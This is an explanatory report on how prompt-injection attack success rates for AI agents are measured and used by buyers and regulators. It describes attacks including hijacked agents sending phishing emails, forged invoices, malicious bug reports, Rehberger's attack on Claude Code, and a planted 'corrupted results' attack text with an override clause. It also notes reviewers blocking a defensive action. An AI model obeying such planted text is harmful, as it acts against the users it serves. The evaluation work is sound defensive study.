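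Much of this is about protecting the AI system from people who might steal or alter it. A contractor could guard a model's files perfectly and still sell an agent that acts on a forged invoice. "Adversarial tampering" might include prompt injection, but the U.S. Congress leaves that interpretation to the department. The framework must include metrics for measuring progress in carrying out the plan, but the section sets no benchmark or minimum score.

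Congress also told the department to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development and to tailor the requirements to what each contractor does with the technology. This would make a single pass mark for every product hard to justify. The protected technology includes software used to evaluate whether a system is trustworthy. This may matter to benchmark publishers, because a contractor that holds a secret set of attacks for the department may have to secure the test as well as the model.

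### CAISI and the comparison with DeepSeek

The standards body CAISI is the most likely source of official scores for federal buyers. In March 2026 it signed an agreement with GSA to support USAi, a platform where federal employees can try AI models. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says CAISI will help develop ways to evaluate performance and security in real government work. The two agencies also plan guidelines for pre-deployment assessments and tools for measuring performance after deployment. MeriTalk's *GSA NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership* reports that CAISI will select and interpret benchmarks and do hands-on testing.

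The agreement sets no pass mark, but it could affect what agencies buy because GSA presents USAi as a place to explore models before making procurement decisions. If the platform shows security results beside each model, a busy official may treat the resulting ranking as a recommendation.

In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison relevant to buyers, evaluating models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against leading US models. It reported that agents based on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model it tested, were on average 12 times more likely than agents based on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they worked with. According to CAISI's later summary, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' login details.

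A ratio like this can't be interpreted without the underlying rates. If attackers succeed against a US model 0.5% of the time, 12 times as often is 6%, but if they succeed 5% of the time, it is 60%. An agency might manage a 6% success rate by having a clerk approve payments, but an agent that obeys attackers 60% of the time would be of little use for handling invoices.

The US government, which published this comparison, also has an interest in the result. Under OMB's purchasing memo, US policy is to buy American AI and maximise its use. The measurements could still be accurate, and differences this large are unlikely to be chance. But a buyer outside the US would have good reason to want another institute to repeat the test.

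In the later Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the model with the highest attack success rate was Gemini 2.5 Pro, an American model. So even if the DeepSeek result was correct, country of origin is a poor substitute for a security test.

Purchasing policy has nevertheless relied on origin. GSA's March draft banned foreign AI systems, and the June draft softened this to a duty to maximise the use of American ones. The final clause still contains requirements about foreign control. Contractors don't have to pass these on to suppliers of fully open models, whose code and training data are public, but Will notes that this exception doesn't cover models with only their weights published. DeepSeek's best-known models are of this kind. A lower attack success rate would not change how the clause treats them, because the rule depends on who controls a model and how much of it is public.

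NIST's other work on the subject is voluntary. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which began in early 2026, is meant to encourage common standards for agents. Its draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations covers how to design, run and report them. Better reporting would help buyers compare scores, but neither project requires vendors to meet a minimum score.

The rules on testing before release are less clear. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to top models, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis argued that the result was a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether test scores influence its decisions.

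### The EU, the UK and Singapore

The EU AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement that an AI product resist attack. Under Article 15, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses, and the provider must address threats such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The provider must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but Article 15 doesn't require the provider to report an attack success rate, and it sets no maximum for that rate.

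The word "appropriate" lets the requirement vary with the product but also makes compliance harder to judge. Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in recognition that the law was passed before the tools for checking compliance existed.

Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. The list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, but not paying a company's suppliers, so an ordinary invoice agent probably wouldn't be covered. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the date when Article 15's duties would start to apply to most listed uses. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

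Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. To help decide which developers have extra duties, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold measures the size of the training run, not how easily someone can hijack the model.

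Public buyers in the EU can also use voluntary model contract clauses, updated in 2025, which come in a full version for high-risk AI systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses turn the AI Act's general requirements into promises by the supplier, and the buyer and supplier fill in the details for the product. A city buying an AI agent to process invoices could add an attack test to the contract, but it would have to design the test and set the pass mark itself.

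The UK's main text on the subject is the voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, which the government published in January 2025. Developers who follow its 13 principles test their systems as part of a security assessment before release. The code recommends independent testers with relevant skills but doesn't specify a benchmark. UK guidance for public buyers is mostly about disclosure and includes optional questions for bidders about their use of AI.

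Singapore's governance framework specifically for agents, published in January 2026, is also voluntary. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can access, decide where a person must approve its actions, test it before deployment and monitor it afterwards. For the invoice agent, this would mean restricting the accounts it can pay and requiring approval for large sums. These deployment rules remain useful even when nobody knows the model's attack success rate.

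| Rule or guidance | Legal force | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OMB memo M-25-22 | Binds US agencies | Test result, from the agency or the vendor |
| OMB memo M-26-04 | Binds US agencies | Documents, including benchmark scores |
| GSA clause | Binds contractors through the contract | Access for government tests, notices and records |
| Section 1513 | Binds the Defense Department, which must write rules for contractors | Security process |
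| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binds providers of high-risk systems once it applies | Security process and documents |
| EU model clauses | Voluntary until in a contract | Whatever the parties agree |
| UK security code | Voluntary | Testing process |
| Singapore's agent framework | Voluntary | Testing and oversight process |

### What private buyers ask vendors for

A private buyer usually starts with a security questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance publishes one for AI, in which vendors describe their security controls. A vendor that has tried only ten old attacks on last year's model could answer "yes" when asked whether it tests for prompt injection. The buyer learns more by asking for the test report, including how many attacks the testers tried, how many succeeded and which version they attacked.

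Buyers may also ask for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 for managing AI inside an organisation. To earn it, a company must assess the risks of its AI systems, consider their effects on people, choose safeguards and audit its own work. An outside assessor checks that the company has these processes and follows them. The standard sets no maximum attack success rate, so a vendor could hold the certificate even if its invoice agent obeyed one forged invoice in five. AIUC-1, a newer private standard for agents, adds attack testing.

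The certificate still has some value, because a vendor with a working process for handling incidents is more likely to tell customers when an attack succeeds and to fix the weakness. A benchmark score offers no assurance of either, so the two complement each other.

Companies with enough bargaining power can ask vendors for terms like those in the federal rules. Zava recommends asking for a period when both the old and new models are available, and running the same cases on each. It also recommends trying this access during the pilot, before signing, because a right to test is of little use if the vendor has no working way to provide it. A small company may not be able to negotiate such terms, but it can still keep a few dozen forged invoices of its own and test the agent on them whenever the vendor announces a new model.

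### Three ways a law could use a score

A law could require AI agents to meet a minimum security score. For example, agents that handle payments might have to keep their attack success rate below 5% on an official test. The best argument for this is that many people who could be harmed have no say in the purchase. If a hospital's agent leaks patient records, the patients bear much of the harm, though they didn't choose the product. A minimum score protects them without requiring every hospital to employ people who can test an agent by attacking it. It is also easier to enforce than a requirement for "appropriate" security.

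The main argument against basing purchasing, insurance or regulatory decisions on security ratings is that current tests are too imprecise. Suppose the official test consists of 50 independent attacks, and a product passes if no more than two succeed. A product with a true attack success rate of 6%, which should fail, would pass about 42% of the time, and one with a rate of 4%, which should pass, would fail about 32% of the time. With 1,000 attacks and a limit of 50 successes, these error rates fall to roughly 10% and 5%.

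Even with a bigger test, the regulator still has to decide which attacks to include, how many tries attackers get and which safeguards to leave switched on. It then has to revise those choices as attackers learn, while vendors that have built products around the old test lobby to keep it. A threshold would be easier to defend for excluding very bad products than for separating two reasonably good ones. There is little case for letting an agent handle payments if it obeys half of a set of simple, well-known attacks, and small errors in the test won't change that.

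The second option is a duty to disclose results, which M-26-04 already imposes in a limited form. Disclosure lets each buyer judge a score against its own safeguards. A hospital could reject an agent with a 4% attack success rate while a company that approves every payment by hand accepts it, and both decisions could be sensible. Disclosure also creates a record that researchers can compare with actual incidents.

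Vendors can choose what to disclose. If a product's true attack success rate is 6% and its vendor runs five separate tests of 50 attacks each, there is about a 65% chance that at least one test will show a rate of 2% or lower. The vendor can publish only that result without making a false statement.

A useful disclosure rule would therefore have to specify how vendors report test results. Vendors could report every test they ran on the released version, with the number of attacks, successes and tries, the safeguards in place and the date. They should also report how many ordinary tasks the agent completed. This requires more than benchmark scores on a model card, but vendors that have run the tests already have most of the information.

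The third option is a presumption of compliance. The law sets a general duty, and a vendor that meets a particular standard is presumed to have fulfilled it unless someone shows otherwise. The EU AI Act works this way for products that follow technical standards recognised by the EU. A certificate under an EU cybersecurity scheme can also support a presumption that a system meets the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the Act, as far as the certificate covers them. A future law could treat a benchmark score the same way.

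Vendors would know what the law expects and could still prove compliance in another way, which matters for unusual products. For example, an agent that can pay only a fixed list of suppliers might do badly on a test of its underlying model, but its vendor could show that the agent cannot send money to a stranger. If the law set a minimum threshold instead, the same product might be illegal.

But a presumption shifts the burden of proof to people who may have little evidence. If a company's invoice agent pays a fraudster and the vendor points to the agent's good score, the company has to show that the product was insecure, while the vendor holds most of the technical records. If the official test covered only the model, the vendor may also benefit from a presumption about tools and permissions that nobody examined.

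A legislature could limit the damage by confining the presumption to the version and configuration that the testers attacked. It would then lapse whenever the vendor made a material change to the model, the tools or the safeguards. Vendors update these often, so they would need frequent retesting to keep the presumption, which might make it less attractive to them.

Of the three, disclosure best suits today's scores, because a buyer can discount a doubtful score but a court applying a threshold or a presumption cannot. Thresholds are more reasonable in individual contracts than in legislation. An agency that has tested an invoice agent with its own forged invoices, payment limits and approval steps knows what the score measures, and it can change the threshold in the next contract without waiting for a legislature.

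## Does a good score mean a secure agent?

A good score means that a particular set of attacks, tried a particular number of times, seldom reached a particular goal. An attacker who tries something different may still succeed. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test in which no attack succeeded against its coding agent. Less than three weeks later, a researcher reported making the same product run hostile code in most of his attempts. Both results can be correct because they measure different things.

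### When two success rates can be compared

If one vendor reports an attack success rate of 2% for its invoice agent and a competitor reports 5%, the rates are comparable only if they meet two conditions described by Chouldechova and colleagues. Both rates must estimate the same quantity, which they call conceptual coherence, and each vendor must have measured it accurately, which they call measurement validity. Medical trials have to meet the same conditions. Comparing the share of patients alive three years after one treatment with the share alive two years after another wouldn't show which treatment worked better, even with more patients.

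To define the quantity, testers need a threat model, which specifies what counts as a success, which goals attackers have and how common each goal is, and what knowledge and resources attackers have. One vendor might count only completed payments caused by an outsider who can send a single email. The other might count any change to a supplier's record caused by someone who has practised on a copy of the product. The agent with the 5% rate could then easily be the safer one.

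A model can also do well under one threat model and badly under another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports test results for Claude Opus 5.5, shows the model doing about as well as its predecessor, Opus 5, or better on every prompt injection test included. Those results matter to a company worried about forged invoices from outside. But when Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, which matters if the company is worried about a dishonest clerk.

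Measurement can fail even when everyone agrees on the threat model. Chouldechova and colleagues take most of their examples from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a chatbot to answer a harmful request. One study they examined reported a success rate of over 80% for requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity. They checked the ten requests in that category and found that only one clearly broke the rules, while seven were borderline and two were harmless.

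The judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack worked, introduces errors of its own:

measured rate = (true rate × share of successes the judge catches) + ((1 − true rate) × share of failures it wrongly counts as successes)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two systems, and a judge classifies 80% of the outcomes correctly on each. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%, so the second system looks much worse, but only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. On the first system, the judge recognizes 76% of successful attacks and counts 16% of failed attacks as successes. On the second, it recognizes 90% of successful attacks and counts 30% of failed attacks as successes.

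Counting failed attacks as successes distorts the measured success rate most when the true rate is low, as it now is for many agents. If attacks succeed 1% of the time, and a judge catches 90% of successes but wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes, the measured rate is 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the reported successes are actually failures. A program that inspects the bank's records, like the one in AgentDojo, largely avoids this problem. Deciding whether an email gave away a secret is harder to automate, so buyers should ask how often the judge was wrong on each product.

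### How the number of tries changes the result

If each try has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and a 63% chance in 100. A vendor could therefore report an attack success rate of 1% for this agent and a critic could report 63%, and both would be accurate.

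Researchers have made this mistake in published work. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study in which a new jailbreaking method scored 89% on a Llama 2 model and an older method scored 31%. For each harmful request, the new method generated 392 answers and kept the most promising one, while the older method generated only one. Even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

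The team then sent a smaller Llama 2 model 160 plain requests with no jailbreaking trick, 50 times each, at a setting that makes the answers more random. At least one of the 50 answers counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published jailbreaking methods had scored 88% on that model, though with a slightly different judge. Much of the success that seemed to come from the attackers' skill may therefore have come from repeated attempts.

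The formula assumes that every try is equally likely to succeed, but real agents are more vulnerable in some scenarios than in others. In a hypothetical example, 2% of tries succeed against model A in every scenario, while tries against model B always succeed in 5% of scenarios and never in the rest. The table shows the share of scenarios in which at least one try succeeds.

| Tries per scenario | Model A | Model B |
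|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 3 | 6% | 5% |
| 10 | 18% | 5% |
| 100 | 87% | 5% |

Model A looks better at one try, but model B is ahead from the third try onwards. If a publisher reports only one row, its choice of row determines which model looks better.

Which row of the table matters depends on the harm. A single leak exposes a customer list, so a company protecting one from a persistent attacker should prefer model B, which leaks it in 5% of scenarios instead of 87%. With forged invoices, the total number paid matters. If each of many companies receives 100 forged invoices, a company using model A pays about two of them. With model B, 95% of companies pay none and the other 5% pay all 100, an average of five per company. An insurer covering all of them would expect to pay out more than twice as much for model B. However, model B's weak spots are easier to find and fix, because a tester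 who hits one will see the model fail every time.

### What system cards report

Anthropic's system cards report how often attacks succeed over different numbers of attempts. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from a card published in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attacks failed. When the model used a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

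If each attack attempt in the screen-based test had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 20 attempts would have broken about 98% of cases. But about a fifth of cases withstood 200 attempts, so the model was more vulnerable in some cases than in others. The success rates without and with safeguards match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have had as few as 14 scenarios. In that case, the safeguards protected three scenarios that would otherwise have been broken.

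More recent models do better. The Decoder reports that in a Gray Swan test of indirect injection, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic listed resistance to injection among the areas where Opus 5 had improved most. In a September card, it called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection.

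The 2.0% figure covers only the first 15 tries. If Opus 5 is equally vulnerable in every case, each try has about a 0.13% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is 13%. If it always fails in 2% of cases and never in the others, that chance stays at 2%. A company that expects persistent attackers needs results for more tries to know which estimate is closer.

The summary at the front of a system card can also be more favorable than the results. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. The researchers criticized Anthropic for reporting this quietly beneath a reassuring headline, and they found similar regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. Buyers should read the detailed results and compare them with the previous model's.

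Some attack success rates are now so low that the test may no longer be hard enough. hugobowne's *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that on a benchmark from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming project, 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier 2026 model, and the rate stayed near zero at 100 attempts. In that project's 2025 study, ten attempts were enough to break most models in nearly all scenarios. The drop is probably real progress, but attackers can also use attacks that aren't in the benchmark.

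### Attackers who adapt

In its earlier hijacking test, which used AgentDojo and a 2024 model, CAISI measured how much the result depends on the attacks used. The strongest existing attack for the benchmark succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then developed new attacks against that particular model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The agent had not changed, so the first score had greatly understated how vulnerable it was.

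The same thing has happened to software sold or published as protection against attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, from October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

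These tests can be fair even though most fraudsters don't have a research team and a company's agent won't tell them how close they came. An attacker can practise on a purchased copy, and CAISI reports that some families of attacks work across many scenarios and models, so one person's effort can serve many others. A test with fixed attacks gives a reasonable idea of how an agent handles copied attacks, but little idea of what happens when someone has a good reason to target that agent.

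Attackers can also switch to a kind of attack that the test leaves out. Vaughan (2026), in *Agent Data Injection*, puts the success rate of planted instructions at 0.0% to 0.7% across modern agents, then describes work by Choi and colleagues on injected data, a separate category of indirect attack. For example, a forged invoice could state a new account number for a real supplier. A filter that looks for commands would miss it because the invoice doesn't tell the agent to do anything.

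Coding agents face a similar problem with bug reports. Vaughan (2026) summarises IssueTrojanBench, a July 2026 benchmark in which Singh, Yang and Chen hid malicious requests in reports of bugs that an agent had to fix. Over 4,176 runs on Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop, 66.5% of the malicious requests got past every safeguard. Agents tend to treat a bug report as part of the user's assignment, whereas a web page is more obviously someone else's text. The 66.5% and 0.7% figures therefore come from different threat models and do not contradict each other.

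### The Claude Code Auto Mode case

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. In its manual mode, it asks the user to approve individual actions. In Auto Mode, a second AI system reviews the actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explained why the company was making Auto Mode the default for most individual and team customers from 14 August.

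Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether prompt injection could make agents cause irreversible harm, such as data theft or financial fraud. The testers wrote 72 scenarios, kept them secret from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in Auto Mode, and none succeeded against Fable 5 or Sonnet 5. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the Codex agent with a similar automatic reviewer, 42 of 720 attempts succeeded (5.83%).

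The zero is weaker evidence for Auto Mode than it seems, because the Claude models had an average attack success rate of only 0.09% with no permission checks. If that average covers the same three models, it comes to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto Mode had almost nothing to block, so the test mostly shows that the models resisted these attacks. The reviewer made a visible difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a rate of 19.03% without it.

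Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the results, so the attacks weren't designed for any model in the comparison. That helps make the comparison between products fair, and the gap between 19.03% and 0.09% is too wide to dismiss. But a serious attacker targeting Opus 5 would tune the attacks against that model.

#### What zero failures can rule out

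If an agent passes all of n independent trials, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. For 720 trials, that is 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario aren't independent, because a model that resists an attack once will often resist it again. It is safer to count the 72 scenarios, which gives about 4%.

Suppose 1% of all possible scenarios of this kind would always defeat the agent. A random set of 72 scenarios would miss all of them 48% of the time. If 2% would defeat it, the set would miss them all 23% of the time, and if 5% would, 2.5% of the time. A clean result on 72 scenarios is therefore good evidence against a weakness that affects 10% of scenarios, but poor evidence against one that affects 1%.

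Even this calculation assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. An attacker can look for an attack the testers didn't think of, and repeating the test any number of times can't put an upper limit on the chance that such an attack succeeds.

#### Rehberger's attack

In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who publishes as wunderwuzzi, asked Claude Code to summarise a web page he controlled. In successful runs, the agent executed his code on the computer. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that he tested three variants of the attack five times each, with success rates between 60% and 80%.

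Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, gives the individual counts as three, three and four successes out of five, for a total of ten out of 15, or 67%. If we treat the runs as independent tries at one attack, the 95% interval is about 38% to 88%. Rehberger called the results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. The exact rate hardly matters here, because an attack that works even a third of the time is a serious problem for anyone who uses the agent on unfamiliar web pages.

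*Exploit Brief*, from the policy research group AI Now Institute, also demonstrates a successful attack on other Claude models in Auto Mode and on GPT-5.5 in Codex's automatic review mode. One working attack is enough to prove that a weakness exists. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish this kind of proof from work that measures how common a weakness is.

Rehberger's 67% and Anthropic's 0.00% measure different things, so the first doesn't correct the second. For Anthropic's figure, Trajectory Labs averaged results over 72 scenarios, using attacks carried over from an older model. Rehberger counted how often a few variants of one purpose-built attack worked. Because he built that attack for Claude Code, his result can't show whether Codex is safer.

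The two tests may even use different definitions of prompt injection. Crosley reports that the programmer Simon Willison came to agree with a reader that Rehberger's attack was something else, because the model never obeyed an instruction from the attacker. Rehberger had arranged files and web responses so that the agent's reasonable decisions led it to run a stranger's code on the user's computer. A benchmark that counts only obeyed instructions would leave this attack out, though the distinction probably matters little to the victim.

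#### A convenience feature or a security guarantee

Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic, which told him the product was working as designed. By his account, Anthropic regards Auto Mode as a convenience and doesn't promise that its classifier, the AI system that reviews actions, will stop every attack. Anthropic held that the real protection comes from isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and restricting its network access. In its August announcement, the company had also acknowledged that Auto Mode doesn't eliminate risk and recommended that people still review high-stakes changes themselves.

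That is a sensible account of what a classifier can do, but it fits badly with how Anthropic presented the score. According to Rehberger, Boris Cherny of Anthropic had posted that layered defences could cut indirect injection to approximately zero on unseen attacks, a category that included Rehberger's own attack. A customer who took the near-zero figure as a property of the product had little reason to set up the isolation Anthropic was relying on.

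Crosley also mentions that the reviewer can block defensive actions. In a few runs, Claude noticed that the computer had been compromised and tried to stop the hostile program, but Auto Mode blocked the command. Ending a program by force can look dangerous whether an attacker or a defender does it. A test that records only whether attacks succeed would not count this as a separate failure, although blocking the command could let an attacker stay longer.

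There is still a good case for Auto Mode, because the alternative is a person clicking "approve". Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding task and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Auto Mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

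The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Even so, a gap this wide is hard to explain by carelessness alone. Auto Mode can be much better than a tired human reviewer and still be easy for a determined attacker to get past. The invoice company should save human approval for a few important decisions, such as adding a new payee, because a clerk who approves 200 routine payments a day may stop reading them.

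### Low scores from agents that can't carry out the attack

An agent can also get a low attack success rate by being bad at its job, which researchers at Meta called "security by incompetence". Their 2025 benchmark, *WASP*, tested agents that use websites. The agents started to follow the attacker's instructions in up to 86% of cases but finished the attacker's task in at most 17%.

This sort of security disappears when the agent improves. Suppose an invoice agent obeys a forged instruction half the time but completes only one in ten of the payments it then attempts, so its attack success rate is 5%. If the vendor installs a more capable model that completes nine in ten, the rate rises to 45%, even though the agent still obeys forged instructions only half the time. A buyer who sees only the 5% rate would have no warning of this increase.

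Testers can detect the problem by reporting how often the agent began to follow the attacker's instructions, as well as how often it finished carrying them out. It also helps to report the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, which Anthropic's announcement doesn't give for the Trajectory Labs scenarios. Claude models are clearly capable of the work, so incompetence probably doesn't explain the zero, but overcautious blocking could have contributed.

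### Why the same model scores differently in different products

The harness accounts for much of the remaining variation. Claude Code has several layers of defence. Anthropic trains the model to resist injections, a separate check scans incoming text for hostile instructions, and the Auto Mode reviewer checks what the agent is about to do. *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) reports that the reviewer receives the agent's proposed actions but not the text that its tools return. This keeps an attacker from addressing the reviewer directly, but the reviewer can also miss why a harmless-looking command is dangerous.

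The layers of protection don't necessarily come with the model. The Decoder reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, but only with Auto Mode switched on. A company that builds its own invoice agent around Opus 5 gets the model's training but has to supply or switch on the other protections. Anthropic advised readers to treat the Trajectory Labs results as measuring the underlying model, because the testers used their own browser connection and left out the safeguards built into the official ones.

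An agent's tools and permissions also affect its score. A model that resists an attack delivered as text may follow the same message in a screenshot, and Anthropic's comparison found that attacks succeeded at different rates by these two routes. An agent that can only draft payments will pass a test that counts completed transfers, whatever model it uses.

Harnesses also change quickly. Trajectory Labs tested the versions available on 17 July, but by the time Anthropic published the results on 7 August, OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer that could have changed the results. Crosley notes that Anthropic narrowed what Auto Mode approves within a week of Rehberger's post, though it is unclear from the release notes whether the changes would have stopped the attack. Models change too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two new models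 in November. Raters should therefore report the version of the harness as well as the model.

### Scores and real incidents

No published study appears to have tested whether agents with better security scores suffer fewer successful attacks in real use. The evidence that a score predicts harm is therefore indirect. It comes from tests that resemble real attacks or from real use with no known attacker.

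Research by the security company Zscaler is an example of the former. Hyrax's *Prompt Injection Is Architectural. Your Model Can't Save You* (2026) summarises its findings on two active campaigns that planted hidden instructions for coding agents on websites. Zscaler tested 26 models, and four of them sent a payment to an attacker's account. This shows that criminals are trying such attacks and that the choice of model can matter. But those payments were made in Zscaler's own tests, so they don't show how many companies lost money or which models those companies were using.

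Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in Auto Mode. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also concerns the agent's own mistakes, so it can't validate a prompt injection score.

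A proper study would be difficult to run. To distinguish a true attack success rate of 2% from one of 4% by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need records of roughly 1,100 real attacks on each product, including failed attacks, which companies rarely notice. They would also need to know what each agent was allowed to do, because customers may give more access to an agent with a good score. The better-rated product could then have larger losses even if its model was harder to fool.

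## How stable are the published rankings?

Models close together in a security ranking often swap places when testers move the attack text, use another benchmark, repeat the test a month later or change the judge. Large gaps are more stable, so a ranking is more reliable for identifying a much weaker model than for showing that the model in first place is safer than the one in third.

A rank inversion is a pair of models whose order reverses when the test conditions change. Thirteen models make 78 pairs. If two rankings agree completely, none of the pairs reverse, and if the rankings have nothing to do with each other, about half do. When there are no ties, the share of reversed pairs converts directly into a standard measure called Kendall's tau:

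tau = 1 − 2 × (reversed pairs ÷ all pairs)

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 when one ranking is the other upside down.

### Moving the attack text

An agent reads a description of each of its tools before it starts work, and it reads each tool's output as it works. Both are injection surfaces, meaning places where hostile text can enter the agent. Suppose the invoice agent has an add-on that converts currencies. A fraudulent supplier can put hostile text in an invoice, and the agent will read it in the output of the tool that opens the invoice. The add-on's developer, or someone who has broken into the developer's account, can put the same text in the add-on's description.

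Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, tested whether the ranking depends on which surface is attacked. They ran 13 models on AgentDojo and gave each agent a tool that the attacker controlled. The attack text warned that the tool would produce corrupted results unless the agent first carried out the attacker's task. The researchers put the same text in either the tool's output or its description and changed nothing else.

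Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) changed order between the two surfaces. That gives a tau of 0.10, so the ranking on one barely predicts the ranking on the other. The table shows six of the models, with attack success rates averaged over AgentDojo's four simulated workplaces.

| Model | Text in the tool's output | Text in the tool's description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
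| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.9% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Mistral-Large | 61.6% | 53.6% |

Gemini-3-Flash ranks above GPT-4.1 on the usual test, which places attacks in tool outputs, so a buyer relying on that test would pick Gemini. But attacks through tool descriptions succeed about 11 times as often against Gemini as against GPT-4.1.

A few models account for much of the instability. Gemini-3-Flash is part of 11 of the 35 reversed pairs, and without it the share falls to 24 of 66 pairs (36%). Sakib and colleagues also measured how much the usual test, which covers only tool outputs, understates a model's risk on the worse of the two surfaces. The average gap is 9.1 percentage points, but the median is 1.4, so for most of the models the usual test either covers the more dangerous surface or gives a similar result.

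An attacker who can reach both tool outputs and tool descriptions will use whichever works better. When the researchers compared the tool-output ranking with a ranking based on the surface where each model did worse, 15 of the 78 pairs of models changed order (19.2%). This figure is more useful to a company whose agent uses other people's add-ons. A company that writes and checks all its own tool descriptions can rely more on the tool-output ranking.

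The best scores were among the most misleading. Only GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash had an attack success rate below 10% on tool outputs, and both were far above 10% on tool descriptions. A regulator that set a 10% limit and tested only tool outputs would have passed both models, even though neither met that limit on tool descriptions.

The study used one main attack text, and changing that text affected the results. On a few models that were vulnerable through descriptions, the full text worked 42.2% of the time, and removing its claim to override earlier instructions raised the rate to 58.3%. The study tested eight models on 175 combinations of user task and attacker goal, and the other five on 403. Some of the differences between models may therefore come from the mix of cases, though this doesn't affect the comparison between a model's own two results.

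Sakib and colleagues use two methods to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the share of reversed pairs. The main text gives 39.7% to 52.6%, and the appendix gives 33.3% to 57.7%. Even at the lower end of the wider interval, a third of pairs are reversed.

The researchers repeated the experiment with four models in a small test outside AgentDojo. Gemini-3-Flash was again far weaker on descriptions, where every attack worked, than on outputs, where none did. GPT-4.1 was again weaker on outputs. But Llama-3.3-70B, which had been much weaker on outputs in AgentDojo, was now weaker on descriptions, where 75% of attacks worked, compared with 25% on outputs. The numbers are rough because there were only 40 runs on each surface, but a model's weaker surface may depend on the test.

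Within AgentDojo, a model's weaker surface was fairly predictable. Its results in three workplaces correctly predicted the weaker surface in the fourth 76.9% of the time, although the interval is wide (59.6% to 92.3%) because there were only 13 models. Guessing the weaker surface from other developers' models worked less well than simply testing tool outputs. By trying five cases on both surfaces and then choosing the one that looked worse, testers could recover about 73% of the risk that testing outputs alone had missed.

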